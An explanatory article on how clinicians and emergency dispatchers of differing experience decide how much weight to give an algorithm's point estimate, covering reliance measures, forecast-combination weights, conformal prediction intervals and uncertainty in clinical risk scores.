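# How experienced and novice clinicians decide whether to trust an algorithm's point estimate

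## The decision, the people who make it and the terms used to judge it

Clinical decision aids are programs that give a health worker a prediction or recommendation and leave the decision to the worker. Many show a single value, such as an arrival time, a risk score or a diagnosis. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human–computer interaction study how much people let such a value change what they do, and whether experienced clinicians treat it differently from beginners.

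Two patients in central Sweden are waiting for an ambulance, and one ambulance has just come free. Nurses at the dispatch centre have spoken to both callers and given both patients a low priority. The ambulance dispatcher ticks the two names on the screen and presses a button, and a coloured mark appears beside the patient with the higher risk score. A statistical model calculates the scores from the nurses' notes and the callers' answers. The mark is red if the model's confidence is high and orange if it is low. The dispatcher talks to the nurses and sends the ambulance to one of the two patients. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this arrangement, in which the median time from pressing the button to dispatching the ambulance was about a minute and a half.

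The dispatcher has to decide how much to trust the mark. The colour helps a little, but nobody can tell from the colour alone whether red marks are right 90% of the time or 70%.

### What the aids show, and to whom

The output takes several forms. It can be a time in minutes, as in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), where the example is an ambulance that should arrive in 12 minutes. A risk score is a number that ranks patients by danger, though the Swedish dispatchers saw only which patient ranked higher. Other aids give a category, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photographed skin lesion. An alert appears only when the estimate crosses a threshold. Spangler and colleagues discuss an earlier program of this kind, for spotting cardiac arrest during emergency calls. When no alert appears, that is also a prediction, and it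 is easy to overlook.

The users differ at least as much. Even dispatchers have very different schooling. In most Swedish regions, a national operator answers the emergency number. Its staff have a high-school education and a 14-week course, and need no medical training, according to *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022). They can bring a registered nurse, who has a three-year degree, into a difficult call. In the two regions described in the opening scene, nurses take the calls themselves, an arrangement that Spangler and colleagues call relatively rare. Outside the dispatch centre, triage nurses sort arriving patients by urgency, ward and emergency physicians receive risk scores and treatment suggestions, and image readers such as radiologists and dermatologists receive a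 proposed finding.

Researchers have studied doctors far more than nurses or ambulance staff. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Fully qualified doctors took part in 42 of them, doctors in training in 24, nurses in three and ambulance staff in one. The task was diagnosis in 36 studies, and the material was images or video in 29. Only two studies took place in a working clinical environment. Most of the evidence about experience therefore comes from doctors looking at images in a survey or a laboratory. Jackson and colleagues warn that reading an image may depend more on visual search than other clinical decisions do, so applying these results to a dispatcher with a queue of callers requires some caution.

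### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

A point estimate is a single predicted value or category with no statement of how far off it may be. An arrival time of 12 minutes, shown alone, is a point estimate. Reliability information is any indication of how often predictions are wrong or by how much, such as a range of minutes, a percentage or a past error rate. The red and orange on the Swedish screen are a crude form of it.

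Trust and reliance are easily confused. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See treat trust as the attitude that automation will help the user achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. Reliance is the user's behaviour in following, adjusting or rejecting the advice. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance from the decisions people make.

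Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A dispatcher may trust the aid but have no time to consult it. Another may think poorly of the aid and follow it anyway because nothing better is available. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give this second possibility as one reason for measuring trust and reliance separately.

Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and how good the advice is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when it falls short. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows differences in the system's capability. Suppose red marks are right much more often than orange ones. A dispatcher who gives both the same weight has poor resolution, even if that weight is about right on average.

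This makes calibration harder to measure than it sounds. Katzke, Corazza and Yalçıner (2026) object that researchers often assess it through global trust ratings that are not tied to evidence of how the system performed. The objection seems sound, because nobody can tell whether a rating of five out of seven is too high or too low without knowing the system's error rate. Asking users whether they feel able to judge when to trust the system does not solve the problem. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) treats that feeling as perceived calibration and distinguishes it from actual calibration, since a user can be sure of judging well and still judge badly.

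Model calibration is a separate concept that describes how closely the probabilities a model gives match the observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to each of a hundred patients, about twenty should have the outcome. The same idea applies to a prediction interval, a range built to contain the true value in a stated share of cases. Abid and colleagues built 90% intervals for ambulance travel times. With their simplest method, the intervals contained 89.1% of the true times in the test data, but only about 83% for the longest quarter of trips. A model, like a user, can therefore look well calibrated on average but do worse in a particular kind of case.

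None of this depends on how people use the model's output. A dispatcher can treat every 60% recommendation from a perfectly calibrated model as a certainty. A model that overstates its confidence may also do little damage because its users have learnt to discount it.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

A clinician can follow advice or reject it, and the advice can be right or wrong. That gives four outcomes.

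| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | **Under-reliance** |
| **Advice is wrong** | **Over-reliance** | Appropriate self-reliance |

Over-reliance is also called automation bias. Strictly, clinicians over-rely on advice only when their own judgment would have been better than the advice, and under-rely on it only when their own judgment would have been worse.

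Many researchers report a simpler measure, the rate of agreement, which is how often the final decision matches the advice. In an invented example, three clinicians each make 100 choices between two patients. The aid picks the right patient 80 times, and each clinician agrees with it 80 times.

| Clinician | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
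|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

Clinician A catches every error the aid makes. Clinician B follows four-fifths of the advice whether it is right or wrong, and so does not distinguish good advice from bad. Clinician C rejects advice only when it is right. All three agree with the aid 80% of the time, so the agreement rate cannot separate them. B and C would both have done better to follow the aid every time, which would have raised their agreement to 100% and their correct decisions to 80. High agreement is therefore not evidence of too much reliance unless it is broken down by whether the advice was right.

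A second problem with agreement is that it can be coincidental. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers chose the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of cases when they could see the mark and in 54.0% when they could not, so much of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

To rule out coincidental agreement, researchers ask for a first answer before they reveal the advice. They can then count how often people switch to the advice (the switch fraction) or measure how far they move towards it (the weight of advice, which runs from 0 for no move to 1 for full adoption). *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classes both as descriptions of what people do and treats appropriate reliance as harder to measure. A high switch fraction can include many cases in which the person was wrong to switch.

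Knowing the clinician's first answer also settles an ambiguity in the four-outcome table. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a lesion is benign, the aid agrees, and the lesion is malignant. Raees and Papangelis describe an older way of counting that counts this as over-reliance. A newer one, from 2023, leaves the case out because the dermatologist would have been wrong without the aid. It includes only cases where the first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible results: a user whose first answer was right can keep it or switch to the wrong advice, and a user whose first answer was wrong can keep it or switch to the right advice.

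Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted in this way with 223 dermatologists who classified images of skin lesions. In 569 cases the first answer was right and the advice wrong, and the dermatologists kept their answer in 487 of them, or 86%. That looks like good judgment. But in 1,384 cases the first answer was wrong and the advice right, and they changed it in only 139, or 10%. They moved in 10% of the cases where moving would have helped, and in 14% of those where it did harm. On these counts their resistance to bad advice looks more like a general reluctance to change an answer. (On a separate measure of reliance, Küper and colleagues did find a difference in favour of correct advice, but a very small one.)

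A drawback of the two-step method is that having to commit to a first choice may change how people take the advice. A dispatcher at work does not write down a first choice before looking at the screen. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found better joint performance when the recommendation came before the clinician's own assessment. Even so, a claim about calibration needs at least results split by correctness, and only 13 of the 45 studies in the review split them.

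### Three things called experience

Researchers usually measure experience by years in the role or grade of training, probably because this information is easy to collect. The studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed typically used these measures to separate experts from non-experts, for instance a subspecialist from a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) or a medical student.

Measured skill is how often a person gets the task right without the aid. It matters more than years of experience in deciding whether to take advice, because the sensible choice depends on whether the person or the aid is right more often. Training is a poor substitute for measuring skill. Torlén Wennlund and colleagues compared Swedish emergency calls from 2015 that a dispatcher handled alone with calls in which a registered nurse assisted. The priority matched the ambulance crew's later assessment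 in 50.7% of the dispatcher-only calls and 41.5% of the nurse-assisted calls. Dispatchers chose which calls to refer, with no fixed criteria, and presumably referred the difficult ones, so the difference does not show that nurses are worse at the job. But a researcher who had labelled the nurse-assisted calls "expert" and assumed higher accuracy would have been wrong about these data.

Familiarity with the aid is a separate kind of experience, which comes from having seen this particular program be right and wrong. Küper and colleagues distinguish medical experience from what they call technology expertise, which they measure as a liking for engaging with technology and a sense of control over it. Someone can have plenty of both and never have used the aid in question. Only one of the studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues examined how decisions changed over time, so most of the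 senior participants in this literature were probably new to the program they used.

The meaning of "novice" also varies. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, across medicine and other fields, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. A first-year resident is a novice in a different sense, having finished medical school but practiced little.

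### The claim about novices and experts

The common summary of this research is that novices trust decision aids too much and experts trust them too little. Küper and colleagues start from a version of this summary and recommend helping less experienced users who readily trust technology to notice the aid's errors, and encouraging experienced physicians to reconsider their first decisions.

The tally by Jackson and colleagues partly supports the claim. Four of five studies that measured attitudes found that experts trusted the aid less or thought it less helpful. Of the ten that measured behavior, five found that experts followed the advice less often, and five found no clear relationship.

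Clinicians who follow advice less often are under-relying on it only if the advice was worth following. Suppose an aid is right in 80% of cases, a senior physician in 90% and a junior in 60%. With nothing else to go on, the senior will be right more often by ignoring the aid and the junior by following it. If a study recorded only how often each agreed with the aid, the senior would look sceptical and the junior credulous, even though both had chosen sensibly. Jackson and colleagues argue similarly that trust may be roughly appropriate at the level of groups, because the people with least to gain from the aid trust it least. They add that individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

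The claim has two parts. Novices drop a better judgment for wrong advice more often than experts do, and experts keep a worse judgment despite correct advice more often than novices do. Each part needs its own evidence. Experts who change their minds less often than novices will produce both patterns, even if they are no better at spotting the aid's mistakes.

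## What a point estimate leaves out and how much weight it deserves

Abid and colleagues use an ambulance example to explain why a dispatcher might want more than a point estimate. A patient needs an ambulance within 12 minutes, and a decision aid predicts that ambulance A will take 10 minutes and ambulance B will take 11. Given only these estimates, the dispatcher sends A. But if the margin is plus or minus 5 minutes for A and plus or minus 1 minute for B, they suggest that B may be the less uncertain choice for meeting the 12-minute limit.

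The predictions and margins are not enough to calculate how much safer B is, but we can estimate it if we assume that the margins are 90% prediction intervals and that arrival times follow a normal, bell-shaped curve centred on the prediction. A 90% interval then reaches 1.645 standard deviations to each side, where the standard deviation measures the typical size of an error. The standard deviation is therefore about 3.0 minutes for A and 0.6 minutes for B, which gives A about a 75% chance of arriving in time and B about a 95% chance. A dispatcher who chooses A for its shorter predicted time makes a late arrival about five times as likely.

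The margins are useful only to a dispatcher who knows what the arrival time is for, because B is not better for every purpose. If the two errors are independent, A still reaches the patient first about 63% of the time. A is also more likely than B to meet any time limit shorter than 11 minutes and 15 seconds, and less likely to meet any longer one.

Real errors also don't fit a normal curve neatly. Abid and colleagues tested their model on ambulance trips from 2020 and 2021 in Skåne, southern Sweden, and its predictions missed by 4.4 minutes on average. The root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily, was 9.1 minutes. Normally distributed errors with the same average size would have given about 5.5 minutes, so a minority of predictions must have missed by much more than a normal curve would suggest. The 75% and 95% figures are therefore best read as an illustration.

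In a simulated case from Hong Kong, choosing an ambulance by its point estimate meant choosing the slower one. For an evening incident that two depots could serve, Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026), in *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, used Google's predictions of 712 seconds from one depot and 802 from the other. The simulator then moved each ambulance along its route one road segment at a time and got a new prediction from Google after each segment. The first ambulance took 932 seconds and the second took 792.

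Ranges would not have helped the dispatcher choose a depot in this case. Google's optimistic and pessimistic estimates ran from 668 to 1,379 seconds for the first depot and from 646 to 1,233 for the second. Across the simulations, the two depots' ranges overlapped about 99.5% of the time. But overlap can exaggerate the doubt, because separate ranges don't show whether the errors in the two estimates are related. If both ambulances would meet the same traffic jam, those errors rise and fall together, and the difference between the arrival times is more predictable than either time alone.

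### Combining the algorithm's estimate with one's own

Dispatchers usually have some idea of how long a trip will take, and have to decide how far to move from that idea towards the algorithm's number. Statisticians had a method for combining forecasts long before anyone built such aids. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Bates and Granger (1969) with the method, which chooses the weights that minimise the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the combined forecast's error.

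The method assumes that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. Let *u* be the standard deviation of the user's errors and *a* that of the algorithm's. If the two sets of errors are independent, the best weight on the algorithm is

w = u² / (u² + a²)

and the user's own estimate gets the rest. The worse the user's estimates are compared with the algorithm's, the more weight the algorithm deserves. Neither estimate ever gets a weight of zero, because even the poorer one carries some independent information.

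If errors in predicted trip time have a standard deviation of 6 minutes for a novice dispatcher, 3 minutes for an experienced one and 4 minutes for an algorithm, the novice should give the algorithm's estimate a weight of 36 / (36 + 16), or 0.69, and the experienced dispatcher should give it 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36. If both first expect a trip to take 20 minutes and the algorithm's estimate is 12, the novice should settle on about 14.5 minutes and the experienced dispatcher on about 17.

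Independence is a strong assumption. A dispatcher and an algorithm that both learnt from the same past trips will tend to misjudge the same new ones. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (u² − r·u·a) / (u² + a² − 2·r·u·a)

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of university notes, derives this formula by finding the weight that minimizes the variance of the combined error. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two dispatchers' weights grows.

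| | Novice | Experienced dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of own errors | 6 min | 3 min |
| Standard deviation of the algorithm's errors | 4 min | 4 min |
| Best weight on the algorithm, independent errors | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Standard deviation after combining | 3.3 min | 2.4 min |
| Best weight on the algorithm, correlation of 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation after combining | 3.9 min | 2.9 min |

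Correlation between the dispatcher's errors and the algorithm's also removes most of the benefit of combining their estimates. If the errors are independent, the novice's error falls to 3.3 minutes, compared with 4 for the algorithm alone. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 3.9, which is barely better than copying the algorithm, and the experienced dispatcher's error falls only from 3 minutes to 2.9. At a correlation of 0.75, the experienced dispatcher's best weight on the algorithm is zero. An expert who ignores a decision aid may therefore be right to do so if the aid is less accurate and its errors mostly match the expert's own.

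The two dispatchers in the table, like the senior and junior physicians in the earlier example, should respond differently to the same advice, so a difference between them doesn't by itself mean that either is miscalibrated. But if ten years on the job haven't reduced a dispatcher's errors, that dispatcher has no reason under the formula to adjust an estimate less than a beginner does.

People's behavior is at least partly consistent with the formula. *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, as they should under the formula. But people also tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, which the formula justifies only for people who are more accurate than their adviser.

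Another limit of the rule is that it treats an arrival ten minutes earlier than predicted as being as bad as one ten minutes later. For a dispatcher with a patient in cardiac arrest, the late arrival is much worse. *Forecast combinations* describes work by Elliott and Timmermann (2004), who found that the best weights depend strongly on how much worse one kind of error is than the other and on how lopsided the errors are.

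### Weight of advice

From the estimates that people give before and after seeing the advice, researchers calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A dispatcher who begins at 20 minutes, sees an algorithm's estimate of 12 and settles on 17 has moved 3 of the 8 minutes, which is a weight of about 0.38. That weight is almost exactly right for the experienced dispatcher in the table if the errors are independent, but much too low for the novice. Judging whether a person's weight is well calibrated requires comparing it with the best weight for that person, which has to be estimated from the person's accuracy, the algorithm's accuracy and the correlation between their errors.

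The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so the data exclude cases where the two agree. Researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average slightly. The measure also applies only to numerical estimates. A clinician choosing between categories such as "benign" and "malignant" has to pick one and cannot move 36% of the way toward the advice.

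A bigger problem is that a study reporting only the mean weight of advice cannot distinguish a novice who blends the two estimates from one who switches between them. Suppose the novice adopts the algorithm's number outright in 69% of cases and ignores it in the other 31%, with no sense of which estimate is better in a given case. The average weight of advice is 0.69, which looks perfect. But the novice's typical error is 4.7 minutes, compared with 3.3 for someone who moves 69% of the way to the algorithm's number every time and 4 for the algorithm alone.

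Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) raise a different objection in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*. Weight of advice measures only the change in a person's best guess, but advice can also change how wrong the person thinks that guess could be. In the example above, a novice who adjusts their estimate by the right amount should then expect errors with a standard deviation of 3.3 minutes. A novice who makes the same adjustment but treats the new estimate as certain gets the same score, and may promise a caller an arrival time that nobody can guarantee.

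### What the user has to guess

The formula needs the algorithm's error variance, which a point estimate does not include. The user has to guess it, and a bad guess can undo the benefit of the advice.

Suppose the novice believes that the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 8 minutes when the true figure is 4. The novice will give the algorithm a weight of 0.36 and have a typical error of 4.1 minutes, slightly worse than copying the algorithm. If the experienced dispatcher believes the figure is 2 minutes, they will give the algorithm a weight of 0.69 and have a typical error of 2.9 minutes, hardly better than working alone. Both are reasoning correctly from a false belief about the algorithm. Each gives it the weight that would have been right for the other, so someone looking only at the weights could not tell that anything was wrong.

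Using one weight for every case is not ideal either, because the clinician's accuracy and the algorithm's both vary from case to case. *Forecast combinations* notes that the classical result requires error variances that stay the same over time. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues on people who combine their own judgment with an algorithm's. They often rely on the algorithm too much when their own information is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable, as one would expect if they used roughly the same weight throughout.

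Without reliability information, people look for clues, most obviously the distance between the advice and their own estimate. Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight as this distance grew. If the user knew both error variances, the distance would not matter, since the formula does not contain it. But a user who does not know how accurate the algorithm is has some reason to be suspicious of an estimate far from their own. However, a large gap shows only that at least one of the estimates is badly wrong, and when the user is a novice, it is more likely to be the user's.

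### Correcting an estimate before weighing it

Sometimes a clinician has information that the model lacks. The Skåne model uses the origin and destination, the priority, the weekday and hour, the route distance and a travel time that Google calculated in advance. It has no live traffic or weather data. Abid and colleagues note that it cannot account for events such as major road closures.

Suppose the model estimates 12 minutes, but the dispatcher knows that a bridge on the route is closed and that the detour adds 10 minutes. The estimate is biased for this trip, so the weighting formula does not apply to it. The dispatcher should correct the estimate to 22 minutes, rather than lower the algorithm's weight a little, and then combine it with their own first estimate. If the experienced dispatcher first thought 25 minutes, already allowing for the closure, the result is just under 24.

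A researcher who did not know about the bridge would calculate a weight of advice of 0.08 from the original 12 minutes, which would look like an expert stubbornly dismissing a good tool. To tell this from real under-reliance, the researcher needs to know what the dispatcher knew, or at least whether departing from the tool's estimates made the dispatcher's more accurate.

Clinicians who correct an estimate risk counting a factor twice, as a dispatcher would by adding five minutes for the morning rush when the model already allows for it. They need some idea of what went into the estimate to correct it sensibly.

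Some errors are regular enough that a user could learn to correct them. *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Maps' travel-time estimates with ambulance trips in Skåne. Emergency trips took about 54% of the time Google estimated, and routine trips about 87%. Google's estimates for emergency trips were off by 26.8 minutes on average, and a common rule of thumb, that ambulances are 5% faster than cars, reduced this only to 24.5 minutes. The study's machine-learning model was off by 5.6 minutes. (Google's service does not give times for past dates, so the comparison used its estimates for future trips on the same weekday and at the same hour.) A dispatcher who noticed this pattern could roughly halve Google's estimate for an emergency and do much better than one who trusted it a bit less.

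### How to produce a prediction interval

An interval tells the user roughly what the point estimate conceals. The simplest method that Abid and colleagues tried is split conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set a margin for new predictions. It works with any kind of prediction model and does not assume normal errors. For the Skåne trips it goes like this:

1. Divide the 20,738 usable trips at random into 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.
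2. Train the model on the first group only.
3. Let the model predict every trip in the calibration group, and record how many minutes each prediction is off, ignoring the direction.
4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, go about nine-tenths of the way up the list. With roughly 3,100 calibration trips, that is about the 2,800th error, and in Skåne it was 8.8 minutes.
5. Add 8.8 minutes to each new prediction and subtract 8.8 from it.

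Step 4 works because, if a new trip is the same sort of trip as those in the calibration group, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list. It therefore has about a 90% chance of falling in the lowest nine-tenths. The guarantee depends on the trips being of the same sort, a condition called exchangeability. If the region moves a hospital or changes how crews record their arrivals, the old errors may no longer be representative of the new ones.

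The weakness is in step 5, which gives every trip the same margin. A predicted 12-minute trip gets an interval from about 3 to 21 minutes, and a predicted 70-minute trip gets one from about 61 to 79. The first looks far too wide and the second rather narrow. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, describe this as a general problem with split conformal intervals, which can have the right coverage (the share of cases that fall inside) on average without adapting to how noisy each case is.

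Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, proposed a method that adapts the interval's width. It uses two models, one to predict a low value and one to predict a high value, instead of a single model that predicts the expected time. For a 90% interval, only 5% of similar trips should take less time than the low value, and only 5% should take more than the high value. Training moves the predictions towards these values by penalising errors unequally. For the high value, the penalty for underestimating a trip by a minute is 19 times the penalty for overestimating it by a minute, so the model learns to make high predictions.

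The two values form an interval whose width can differ from trip to trip. But these intervals aren't guaranteed to contain 90% of the true times, and Romano and colleagues found that intervals from neural networks could contain far fewer. They therefore add a calibration step, which scores how far each calibration trip's true time lies outside its interval. If the interval runs from 25 to 40 minutes, a trip of 43 minutes scores 3. If the true time is inside the interval, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end, so a trip of 38 minutes scores −2. They sort the scores, take the one nine-tenths of the way up, as before, and move both ends of every interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

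On simulated data, Romano and colleagues' adaptive method gave intervals about a third shorter than those with a fixed margin. In Skåne it gave wider intervals, averaging 20.8 minutes against 17.6, but its coverage was more even across trip distances. With the fixed margin, coverage was too high for short trips and only about 83% for the longest quarter, while with the adaptive method it stayed between 88.9% and 91.6% in all four distance groups.

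### Reliable on average and wrong for the case at hand

Abid and colleagues also ran a deliberately crude check, which shows that good average coverage can hide poor coverage on rare routes. They took the mean travel time in the training data, went 1.96 standard deviations to each side and used that range as the 95% interval for every trip. It contained the true time for 96.5% of all trips, but for only 69.9% of trips on rare routes, which appear 6 to 20 times in the data, and 44.2% on very rare routes, which appear five times or fewer.

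The overall figure hardly registers the failure because so few trips are involved. Very rare routes account for 105 of the 20,738 trips, about half of one per cent. An interval that missed every one of them could still contain more than 95% of all trips. (With so few trips the 44.2% is itself imprecise, though the gap is far too large to blame on chance.)

A label of "95% reliable", a past error rate or an overall accuracy figure would be true of the system as a whole but badly wrong for a call from a remote farm. If the dispatcher uses such a figure in the weighting formula, the algorithm's estimate gets a sensible weight for ordinary trips and far too much weight for unusual ones. If the algorithm's standard deviation rises from 4 minutes to 12 on an unfamiliar route, the experienced dispatcher's best weight on it drops from 0.36 to 0.06, provided the dispatcher still knows the area. The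 dispatcher may not know it, since a route that is rare in the data is probably one the dispatcher has seldom used either.

Designers can use a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction, which sets a separate margin for each group of cases. Abid and colleagues tried it with the three priority levels, and coverage for the longest trips again fell to about 83%, because the groups did not separate long trips from short ones. Designers therefore have to know in advance which differences matter. Very rare routes also have too few past trips to calibrate their own margin.

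### Uncertainty about a patient's risk

A risk score already expresses uncertainty about what will happen to a patient. If a model gives a patient a 30% risk of dying within five years, nobody knows whether this patient will be among the 30 in 100 who die. An interval around the 30% expresses uncertainty about the figure itself, by showing how much it would change if the developers had built the model from a different sample of patients.

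A patient's estimated risk can change a great deal when a model is refitted to a different sample. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (BMJ, 2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues used the same method to build two models of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500. They then refitted each model 10,000 times to random resamples of its own data (bootstrapping) to see how much the predicted risks for the same five people varied. For one person, the model built from 500 patients gave a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% would not know that the model could barely distinguish this patient from one at low risk or one at very high risk.

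Most clinical models give only a single figure, and Riley and colleagues argue that developers should also report how uncertain each patient's estimate is. Health services could then see which models are too unstable to adopt, and doctors could see when to look for more information before acting. Reporting uncertainty would also reveal models whose estimates are much less certain for some groups of patients, usually groups that were scarce in the original data.

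A serious argument against giving weight to the interval is that only the best estimate should affect a decision that has to be made now. If a man has decided to have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%, the width of the interval around his estimate should not change his choice. Riley and colleagues answer partly by showing that the best estimate can itself depend on the uncertainty. In their example, the usual calculation gives 5.1%, which favours a biopsy, but averaging over all the plausible versions of the model gives 4.7%, which does not. This reply seems fairly weak, since it matters only for patients very close to the threshold, and the software could do the averaging and still print a single number. Their point about looking for more information is stronger, because an interval that straddles the threshold is a reason to order another test if there is time for one.

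The weighting formula suggests another reason. A clinician who has examined the patient has their own estimate to combine with the model's, and needs some idea of how precise the model's estimate is to weigh the two sensibly. An estimate based on 500 patients should influence an experienced doctor less than one based on 40,000.

A narrow interval does not prove that the predicted risk is right. Bootstrapping shows how much a model depends on the particular patients in its development data, but not whether the model suits a different hospital. Riley and colleagues describe a test of a breast cancer model on new patients. For those with a predicted 20% risk of recurrence, the new data suggested an actual risk between 25% and 45%.

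Riley and colleagues distinguish reporting uncertainty to doctors from reporting it to patients, which they do not want doctors to do by default. A risk is hard enough to explain without its uncertainty, and some people worry that including it would make patients anxious or less trusting. Patient groups they consulted mostly wanted the information, though one representative acknowledged that some patients would rather not have it. Patients can also respond differently to the same interval. If a man's risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, an 85-year-old with several other illnesses may see no reason for a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old may worry about the 10% and ask for more tests.

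## Explanations offered for the effect of experience

Experienced clinicians may follow a decision aid less than beginners do simply because they need it less, which would be correct under the weighting formula. Researchers have also proposed psychological explanations that do not assume people weigh the advice correctly. Most of the original evidence for these comes from plant operators, students and forecasters. Several of the explanations predict the same rate of agreement between experts and an aid, so distinguishing them requires examining responses to right and wrong advice separately.

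Suppose a novice dispatcher uses an aid to choose between two patients, and rejects 10% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. Some years later, the dispatcher rejects 59% of the wrong advice. If the dispatcher still rejects only 10% of the right advice, the change may reflect greater skill. But the dispatcher may only have become warier of everything the aid suggests. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to say yes or no. In its standard form, someone with exactly the novice's ability who rejects 59% of wrong advice will also reject 30% of right advice.

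| | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 8 | 6 | 78 |
| Experienced and better at spotting mistakes | 8 | 12 | 84 |
| Experienced and only warier | 24 | 12 | 68 |

The warier dispatcher does worse than the novice. In an experiment with only wrong advice, though, the two experienced dispatchers would look equally improved.

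### Self-confidence and trust

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied how people supervise automatic machinery, proposed that operators compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in doing the job by hand. It follows, according to Pak (2017) in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, that people whose confidence exceeds their trust will often forgo the automation. This explains the effect of experience only if confidence grows over the years faster than trust in the tool. A senior nurse and a new one could then use an aid differently even if they trusted it equally.

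The original experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which operators could run manually or by assigning parts of the process to three automatic controllers. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had them rate their trust and self-confidence as faults developed. A statistical model that combined these ratings with each operator's lasting bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of the controllers. A further experiment with different faults replicated the result. Because the model includes the personal biases, these figures do not show how much the comparison of trust with self-confidence contributes.

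Some behaviour in the same plant fits the rule less well. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made manual control difficult. The rest carried on by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. When a fault disabled the automatic controllers, operators did switch to manual. Perhaps those who carried on by hand stayed confident in their own control despite the evidence against it, or perhaps people just stay with manual control unless something forces them to change.

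In a related study from the same research tradition, also with a simulated pasteurisation plant, Muir and Moray (1996) found that trust rested at first on faith in the system and only later on its dependability and predictability. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications, and its entry on the study, *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists one attempt, from 2021, as failed. In that attempt, dependability mattered most throughout. The replication did not test the comparison between trust and self-confidence, but its result is a reason for caution about small simulator studies of this age.

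More recent experiments support the part about self-confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions, rated their confidence and then saw an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, confident people were less likely to adopt the AI's. The odds ratio was 0.58 (1 would mean no relationship) after adjusting for which answers were correct, though the researchers did this analysis after the fact and on a small sample. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's final answers resembled the AI's advice less when they were confident in their own planning and more when they were confident in the AI. The two effects were small and additive, as expected if people respond to the difference between the two kinds of confidence.

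The link from experience to self-confidence has weaker support. The 2022 experiment *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making* found that fourth-year dental students were more confident in reading X-rays than third-year students. But Lee and See describe a 1996 comparison in which students were more self-confident than pilots and handed fewer tasks to the automation. The researcher attributed this to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation. If that is right, experience with a type of machine can raise reliance while experience of the task lowers it, and someone's years in the job may include both kinds of experience.

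If self-confidence explains the effect, experienced users should reject more wrong advice than novices do. They should also reject more right advice, unless they are confident mainly when they are right. The explanation would fail if experienced users and novices who were equally confident about the same case still relied on the advice to different degrees.

### Checking advice against remembered cases

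An explanation more favorable to experts is that they can check the advice against cases they remember. Lee and See cite research finding that expert decision makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative. A senior triage nurse who sees a low risk score may remember similar patients who got worse within the hour. A beginner has no such memories and can judge the score only by a general impression of the algorithm.

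If experienced clinicians judge an algorithm's estimates against cases they remember, their memories should help them recognize right estimates as well as wrong ones. They should therefore reject wrong estimates more often than novices do, but reject right estimates no more often. If they reject more of both, memory does not explain the effect of experience, or at least not by itself.

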